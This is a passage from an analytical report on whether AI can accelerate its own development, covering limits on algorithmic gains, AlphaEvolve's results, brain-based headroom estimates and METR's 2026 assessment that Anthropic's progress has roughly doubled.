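If each part takes half the compute and one becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. The whole process is then 1.8 times as efficient. If that part became free, the gain would still be only twofold. The limit is higher when the part takes up more of the compute to begin with:

| Share of compute at the start | Gain if the part gets 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | Free |
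|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 1.98-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 9.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 50-fold | 100-fold |

A small percentage improvement in one part improves the whole by that percentage multiplied by the part's share of the compute. At a share of 50%, a 1% improvement in the part improves the whole by 0.5%. Once the part needs only a tenth as much compute, its share is 9%, and another 1% improvement in it improves the whole by only 0.09%.

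This is why Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls. Let s be the share of compute that goes to the part AI can improve, and suppose nobody improves the other part. With this cost formula, their condition for accelerating progress becomes

ε(Ȧ₂, A₂) + ε(Ȧ₂, C) × ε(C, A) × s − (1 − s) > 1

The first term is the effect of past improvements on new ones. The middle term is the feedback through more capable AI, and it weakens as s falls. The last term appears because each improvement to a shrinking part does less for the whole.

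Suppose the first term is 0.5 and the two elasticities in the middle multiply to 1.5. If AI can improve a part that takes 90% of the compute, the total is 0.5 + 1.35 − 0.1 = 1.75, well above the threshold of 1. Once that part needs only a sixth as much compute, it takes 60% of the compute still used, and the total falls to 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 1. The whole process is then four times as efficient, but progress slows down from there. Further work on the same part can make the process at most another 2.5 times as efficient. Progress could speed up again if AI learned to improve the other part.

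AI may well begin with the parts that have the least room for improvement. Low-level code, for example, is quick to test, but a chip's peak speed limits how much faster the code can run.

### Gains on well-studied problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows what AI can gain on problems that experts have already worked on for years. A person gives the system a starting program and a way to score it automatically. Language models then propose changes to the code, the system scores each new version, and good versions go into later prompts as a basis for further changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, report the results in mathematics, and *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* gives the sizes of the engineering gains:

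| Problem | Gain |
|---|---|
| Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres | Frees 0.7% of computing resources |
| Matrix multiplication in the training of Gemini, Google's language model | 23% faster on average |
| Attention, the step in which a Transformer compares words | 32% faster |
| Multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications instead of 49 |
| Multiplying matrices of 13 other sizes | 1.3% to 4.5% fewer multiplications |

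AlphaEvolve's 23% speed-up in matrix multiplication reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. The reduction was small because the speed-up applied to only one part of training. Making an operation 23% faster saves about 19% of its time, so if that saved 1% of the total, the operation took roughly 5% of training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, training would have been only about 5% shorter. A 1% saving is worth a lot to a company that spends billions on compute, but it does little to speed up the next round of research.

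The 4×4 result saves only one multiplication, but the saving compounds for larger matrices. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications, Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and the 4×4 result lowers this to 48. Programmers can divide a large matrix into 16 blocks, treat each block as a single number, and use the same method again to multiply the blocks. Matrices with 4,096 rows and columns allow six rounds of this, so going from 49 to 48 removes about 12% of the multiplications.

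Other researchers soon improved on the method, but their versions still use 48 multiplications. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) reduced the rounding errors. In September 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* cut the number of operations besides the 48 multiplications to 204.

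48 may not be the minimum. Nobody knows the minimum even for 3×3 matrices, where AlphaEvolve only matched the best known method, which uses 23 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. They suspect that many of the answers it matched were already optimal. The improvements they illustrate range from less than a thousandth of a percent to about 1.5%. You'd expect gains this small near a limit, but they could also mean that this kind of search is poor at finding completely different methods.

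### How other algorithms stopped improving

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 families of ordinary algorithms. The algorithms in each family give exact solutions to the same problem. Sherry and Thompson counted an improvement only if it changed how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. About half of the families barely improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

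Progress also slowed. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known by then, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that progress may have slowed because some algorithms had already reached their theoretical optimum, because researchers had already found the easy improvements, or because researchers had moved to approximate methods. Their data don't show how much each contributed.

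For some problems, the limit is clear. The maximum subarray problem is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum. For a list of a million numbers, the first method, from 1977, took about 10^18 steps, ignoring constant factors. Within two years, researchers had cut this to 10^12 and then to about 20 million. In 1982, Joseph Kadane found a method that takes about a million steps, roughly a trillion times fewer than the first. Any method has to read every number at least once, so later algorithms can improve on Kadane's only by a constant factor.

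A long period without progress doesn't prove that an algorithm has reached its limit. Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms usually improve in large, infrequent jumps, and Strassen's record of 49 multiplications for multiplying two 4×4 matrices stood for 56 years. How much an algorithm can improve can also depend on the size of the problem. Better methods of finding the nearest point in a data set brought a 15-fold gain for a hundred points, but about a four-million-fold gain for a hundred million.

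### The case for a nearby ceiling in machine learning

Sherry and Thompson's survey covers only problems with exact solutions, so it leaves out learning algorithms. Nobody has proved a minimum amount of compute for training a model that can do research. Progress so far is encouraging, since researchers made training a model to GPT-2's level 700 times faster between 2019 and 2026. But progress on the maximum subarray problem was also extremely fast until it reached its limit, so fast progress doesn't show how much room for improvement is left.

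Scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's error from its training compute, are one reason to expect a nearby ceiling. Gundlach's team fitted curves that level off at a loss of about 1.9. A Transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute to halve the part of its loss above that floor. If research ability depended directly on the loss, even enormous gains in efficiency would eventually improve it very little.

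But the floor limits how well a model can predict text, not how little compute it needs to reach a given level of skill. A tiny fall in average loss might also be the difference between a wrong proof and a correct one. Cunningham and colleagues note that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, over many orders of magnitude. That is some evidence against an approaching limit on capability, although they say compute data since 2024 are scarce. They also say there may be a hard ceiling on what models can do, in which case algorithms could keep getting more efficient without making AI more capable.

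Another reason is that a few inventions produced most of the past gains. Gundlach's team attributed 88% of the progress they could explain to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and data. Without another invention as important as the Transformer, the remaining improvements might be fairly small. This pattern is a good reason to expect uneven progress but weaker evidence of a nearby ceiling, because other families of algorithms also improved mainly through rare jumps.

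### Comparing AI with the human brain

The human brain suggests that there is a lot of room left. People become experts after about a billion seconds of experience, while leading language models learn from trillions of words. Davidson and Houlden turn this comparison into an estimate of how far AI software could improve after it can do all AI research:

1. A human brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime.
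2. They assume that training the first AI able to replace human researchers takes 10^28 operations, and that once trained, it does as much work per unit of compute as a human expert.
3. Its training is then 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. Because both figures are uncertain, they put the gap at two to six factors of ten.

The second step matters a great deal. Training with 10^28 operations would take many times the compute used for the leading models of 2025. If AI reached the same level of capability with 10^26 operations, its software would already be better, and the gap would be only a factor of 100.

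The comparison leaves out evolution, which did a great deal to prepare the brain to learn. But evolution had to pass its results on through the genome, which Davidson and Houlden say can't encode more than about a billion bits. That is far too few to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one. Evolution could therefore have supplied a very good learning algorithm, but not most of what an expert knows. If so, AI researchers could in principle find an equally good algorithm, though the comparison doesn't show how hard that would be.

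Human learning probably isn't optimal either. Davidson and Houlden list the further gains that they think are possible:

| Source of improvement over human learning | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a network as large as the brain | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| Studying only relevant material | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3- to 100-fold |
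| Combining the traits that make some people more able than others | 3- to 10-fold |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3- to 30-fold |
| Direct communication between copies | 3- to 10-fold |

Together these gains come to between 4 and 14 factors of ten. The paper lowers the top of the range to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten.

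The first row gives the largest estimate and is probably the least reliable. It comes from applying the Chinchilla rule of about 20 pieces of data per parameter to the brain. The brain has about 10^14 connections but, if each second counts as one piece of data, sees only about 10^9 pieces in thirty years. By this rule the brain is far too large for its data, and a network with a better balance of size and data could match it with 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute. But if we extend the Chinchilla formula that far, the matching network has only a few hundred million parameters, fewer than the full-sized GPT-2, which is very hard to believe.

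Davidson and Houlden partly avoid this problem by treating headroom as how much more capable models could become with the same compute, rather than how far the compute for human-level ability could shrink. They also accept that the brain may follow a completely different rule. A second of sight and sound may also contain far more information than one word. Leaving out the first row would lower the bottom of the range for gains beyond human learning from about four factors of ten to three. The case for enormous headroom therefore depends partly on that row, but there is a case for substantial headroom without it.

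Most of the other rows are guesses, as Davidson and Houlden admit. They also point out that the total is much larger than any gain on record. Algorithms for language models improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or a little over four factors of ten. The middle of their range is 11 factors of ten, about two and a half times as many. Past progress gives little direct support for a gain that large, though it doesn't rule one out, since nobody has had millions of AI researchers before.

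### Why an explosion with a ceiling could still be large

An explosion needs only enough room for improvement to let progress accelerate for a while. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, r falls steadily from its starting value, r₀, to zero at the ceiling. Progress accelerates until r drops below 1, which happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings between the start and the ceiling. It then slows, gently at first.

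With a ceiling 11 factors of ten away, their rule implies:

| Starting r | Efficiency gain while progress accelerates | Efficiency gain before progress falls back to its initial pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | About 70-fold | About 2,800-fold |
| 1.5 | About 4,600-fold | About 2.6 million-fold |
| 2.4 | About 2.6 million-fold | About 5 billion-fold |

At their median r of 1.2, the acceleration ends long before software reaches the ceiling. If the ceiling were only six factors of ten away, the acceleration would end after a tenfold gain, which is where Erdil and Barnett expect a software explosion to stop for other reasons. Raising the starting r to 2.4 makes a much bigger difference than moving the ceiling from 11 factors of ten away to 16. At r = 1.2, moving the ceiling that far would extend the acceleration only to a gain of about 460-fold.

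These results depend on r falling steadily, and Davidson and Houlden say this assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software was within a factor of ten of its limit, in which case even a starting r of 1.2 would allow acceleration over about ten orders of magnitude. Or returns might fall steeply much earlier, perhaps because further progress required huge experiments that a laboratory with fixed hardware couldn't run.

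For scale, they cite Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold rise in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) might allow a thousand times as many AI researchers, each much more capable and thinking four times as fast. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers, each as capable as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a human, would end up with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human. With a starting r of 1.5 and a ceiling 11 factors of ten away, software could improve a million-fold before progress fell back to its initial pace.

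## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, and AI is probably the main cause. METR reached both judgements after spending eleven weeks with the company's internal data. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development, but it covers only one company, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

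### What METR measured

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. They held about 15 interviews and saw figures on training compute, headcount, past gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents, and test scores for unreleased Anthropic models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Anthropic didn't pay METR, though it supplied free use of its models.

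The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is that progress is now around twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

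The confidence interval doesn't include the uncertainty from METR's choices about how to do the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative choices gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and a result of 1.1 would leave hardly anything to explain.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company hasn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent ones, known only as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. The unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, make it hard to argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued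 at its old rate. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone could still argue this from the public models alone.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the company's acceleration is only a return to normal. The figure for all developers is less affected by one company's slow start, so it deserves more attention than it usually gets.

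All these estimates concern well-specified tasks, where a computer or an expert can check the answer. If models are improving more slowly at vaguer work, the index exaggerates their overall progress. METR also says it might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world abilities. Members of METR's team still disagree, although most of those who worked on the project accept a figure of about two.

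There were good reasons to expect a smaller speed-up. Improvements get harder to find and much of AI's progress comes from growing compute, so a marked acceleration probably requires some other input to grow very fast. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's, but it presented them more cautiously. Its public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. According to that version, the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

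Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2, although the difference between 1.97 and 2 is scientifically trivial. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company would cross it if progress were twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and this were plausibly because AI was automating the research. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

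### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and stresses that this number is very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

If we apply the 80% directly to a doubling, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. The same calculation with the figure of 1.4 for all developers gives only about 1.3, though METR didn't estimate AI's share for other companies.

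Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. The company had the right to remove any non-public information, and it told METR that it was protecting details that could help other developers go faster. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the exact causes would show others how to get the same speed-up. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

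His argument for secrecy is reasonable, but secrecy means the public has to rely on METR's judgement instead of the data it would normally see. Even the people who saw the data found that much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

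The first goes from overall progress to algorithmic progress. Suppose that in a normal year compute and algorithms each supply one unit of progress, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and compute still supplies one, algorithms must supply three, so they are improving three times as fast. If algorithms had instead supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

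The second step converts the speedup in algorithmic progress into an increase in labour. Cotra uses the same kind of formula as Whitfill and Wu, with equal weights on labour and experimental compute and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. If experimental compute grows no faster than before, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. AI must therefore multiply the researchers' labour by four to nine to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast.

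The result changes a great deal with METR's range of estimates and with the weight of labour. This table assumes that algorithms used to supply half of all progress:

| Overall pace, relative to before | Pace of algorithms | Labour needed, with equal weights | Labour needed, if its weight is one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2-fold | 5.8-fold |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8-fold | 22-fold |
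| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23-fold | 111-fold |

Cotra's third step accounts for improvements getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. The number of human researchers is growing only about as fast as before, so AI has to supply the rest. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the necessary research uplift may have reached about ten times, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

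This requirement grows quickly. To take invented but ordinary numbers, suppose efficiency normally triples each year, r is 1, and AI has made algorithms improve twice as fast for four months. Efficiency is then 1.44 times what it would otherwise have been, so research effort must be 1.44 times as high to keep up the pace. Because labour has only half the weight, it must rise by a factor of 1.44 squared, or about 2.1. The necessary uplift therefore grows from four to a little over eight, and would reach 36 after a full year.

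An uplift of 36 is hard to believe. So if progress has been twice as fast since October 2025, AI labour probably did not cause all of the speedup. The returns to research may be well above 1, compute for experiments may have grown faster than before, or, as METR thinks, causes other than AI may have contributed much of the early acceleration.

Even a tenfold uplift would be remarkable. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days of thinking, reading, typing and meetings for every day that passes outside. This would help much more than giving each researcher nine extra colleagues, because a team of ten spends time coordinating and can't always divide up the work. Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much no matter how many people it hired.

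### What researchers report about themselves

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to the Indian Express. Cotra finds the figure surprisingly close to her own estimate.

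METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. An engineer may finish her own work in a twelfth of the time and then wait for a colleague's review or an available chip. Cotra's estimate does little to confirm the polls because it is so sensitive to its inputs. If the true overall acceleration were 1.4 times, her second step would require a threefold uplift, and both numbers would be far too high.

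Staff also have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, and may count work they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. In a survey of technical workers published in May, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The median answer was that AI made people three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. The same people estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. This rise is steady and much less dramatic than in the polls at Anthropic, although few of these workers would have had access to models like Anthropic's unreleased ones.

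Anthropic's earlier estimate of a fourfold gain also met with disbelief. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the estimate means AI is as valuable to the company as having its technical staff do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast without AI. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. Anthropic's survey questions hadn't defined productivity so strictly, and a person who codes four times as fast could easily have answered "four".

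METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier staff survey, concluding in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and had framing problems, and METR's previous research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

Records of finished work avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

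Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what eight times the code implies for research as a whole. Assuming that each line is as useful and as concise as before, he applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. The gain is much less than eightfold because coding is only part of research. For example, if coding has one-third of the weight in research and everything else stays the same, eight times the code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, or two. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the one about quality looks particularly doubtful, since AI can easily write more lines than a task needs.

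These estimates are from different months and measure different things, so some disagreement is natural. At least a twofold uplift at Anthropic by late 2026 seems likely. A tenfold uplift is possible, but nobody outside the company has seen good evidence for it.

### Whether extra research compute explains part of the gain

Tadepalli raised a more specific objection to METR's 80% figure on 28 November 2026. He argued that Anthropic had probably also expanded its research compute, and that this puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

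METR's finding on training compute doesn't resolve this, because training compute could grow at its old rate while the company gave far more chips to experiments. The extra experiments would then produce better algorithms even if AI helped no more than before. Cotra's second step leaves out this possibility because it assumes that experimental compute stays on its old trend.

We can see how much this matters by relaxing that assumption in the same formula. The figures below are only an illustration and don't come from Tadepalli. Suppose that algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast as before, that labour and experimental compute have equal weight, and that AI is responsible for all of the extra labour:

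| Experimental compute, relative to its old trend | Labour uplift needed | AI's share of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.3-fold | 100% |
| 1.5-fold | 4.2-fold | 78% |
| 2-fold | 3.1-fold | 62% |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 50% |
| 4-fold | 1.6-fold | 24% |

The shares are proportional, so if compute and labour each multiply the pace by the same factor, each gets half. AI's share falls below half once experimental compute is more than 2.5 times its old trend. That increase would be large for a single year, but not implausible for a company whose computing power was already growing several-fold a year. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, about twice the old trend would be enough to bring AI's share below half.

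One defense of METR's figure is that METR saw data Tadepalli didn't. Its staff had access to compute figures from many parts of the company and to spending on AI agents over time, so they could have noticed a large shift towards experiments. But we don't know whether their 80% accounts for such a shift, because Anthropic removed the explanation.

The two sides may also count the same chips differently. When Anthropic uses extra chips to train test models, compute is clearly the cause of any extra progress, but when it uses them to run AI agents that write code, the progress depends on both the chips and the agents. METR could reasonably attribute that progress to AI, while someone asking what would happen on fixed hardware could reasonably attribute part of it to compute. On the second view, even a correct figure of 80% would overstate how much of the acceleration would continue if Anthropic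 stopped getting new chips.

### How much research AI does by itself

AI could make people several times as productive while still being unable to do research without them. People at Anthropic told METR that research is speeding up mainly because AI assists people, and that fully autonomous work contributes much less, though there are some signs that it will play a larger role soon.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index gives a rough measure of how much AI has sped up AI research. The company used internal records, including Slack messages, to rate its research work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in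 building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes the company as saying that Claude isn't fully autonomous (AL5) "for any measured subset" of this work. A person still gives the instruction, and so still decides which problem is worth solving.

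The Claude-led work in the index can't by itself account for a tenfold uplift. Even if that work took no human time, research would move only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. Most of a tenfold gain would have to come from the much larger share of work that people and AI do together, which fits what METR heard in its interviews.

Some people have extrapolated the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The projection may be right, but AI probably took over the easiest tasks first. The last tenth could take longer to automate than the first quarter, particularly if it includes choosing research directions.

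About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. That number doesn't measure how much the agents accomplish, because such counts can rise much faster than useful research, as Naam's comparison of token use and experiments at OpenAI showed.

In a small independent test published in July 2026 as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and Anthropic has trained better models since. Still, the result fits the pattern that AI can carry out a project before it can judge whether the project has answered the question.

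Discoveries may be a better measure of progress than hours saved or lines of code, since they are closer to what research is for. In an August 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examine public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms over time to see whether language models have made discoveries more frequent. This avoids relying on staff's self-assessments. But public records leave out the algorithms that AI companies keep secret, which matter most for an intelligence explosion. A rise in discoveries could also come from more people searching, or from AI finding many small results that nobody had thought worth the effort.

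### Why faster progress isn't yet self-sustaining

METR compared the rate of progress before and after October 2025. A self-sustaining acceleration would produce a higher rate in the second period, but so would a single large improvement in research tools. Suppose coding agents made algorithms improve much faster within a few months, but later models added little. The rate of progress would double and then gradually fall as improvements got harder to find. For the first year, this would look much like the start of an explosion, but in an explosion the rate would later rise again.

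METR's tentative evidence that some growth rates have risen further is therefore more relevant than the doubling itself. Cotra is more worried. She considers it a reasonable default that each improvement in AI will speed up researchers further, and her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation depends on this feedback, whose strength is disputed.

The Slack polls provide a crude check on that feedback. Staff said that their productivity had doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. Under the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point on the capabilities index makes research nearly 17% more productive. A doubling meets that threshold if the newer model scores less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5, or less than about 1.5 points higher if labour is only a third of research. So the latest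 step might have been strong enough, even though the average gain of 9% per point up to Opus 4.8 was too small. But this check relies entirely on polls that METR considers very weak evidence.

The findings are encouraging in one respect for people who expect AI researchers to drive an explosion on fixed hardware. If experiments had been a very tight bottleneck, extra labour couldn't have raised the pace of algorithmic progress so much. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, for example, no amount of labour could more than double that pace, whereas Cotra's first step requires a pace about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Anthropic's hardware was certainly not fixed, however, and the argument fails if the company also expanded its experimental compute, as Tadepalli thinks it did.

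The findings give less support to the view that chips and money are already driving an intelligence explosion. Training compute kept growing, but METR doesn't think it grew faster, so the recent acceleration didn't come from a loop in which revenue from better models funds larger training runs. That loop could still become stronger. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic was planning what could be the largest stock market listing ever, which would give it a great deal of money for chips.

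Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which suggests that better methods made a large difference. That fits poorly with Sutton's view if he means that computation explains nearly all progress. But Anthropic found those methods partly by running tens of thousands of AI agents, which takes a lot of compute. This is close to what Sutton recommends, if his lesson applies to research as well as to the systems it produces.

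The speed-up is consistent with the sceptics' view that improvements get harder to find, since AI labour may have grown faster than the difficulty for a year. Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak for AI to keep progress accelerating by itself, and a doubling at a company that is still adding people and chips doesn't contradict that.

METR looked for signs that research was getting harder. It saw no strongly diminishing returns, and no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It concludes there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its current assessment.
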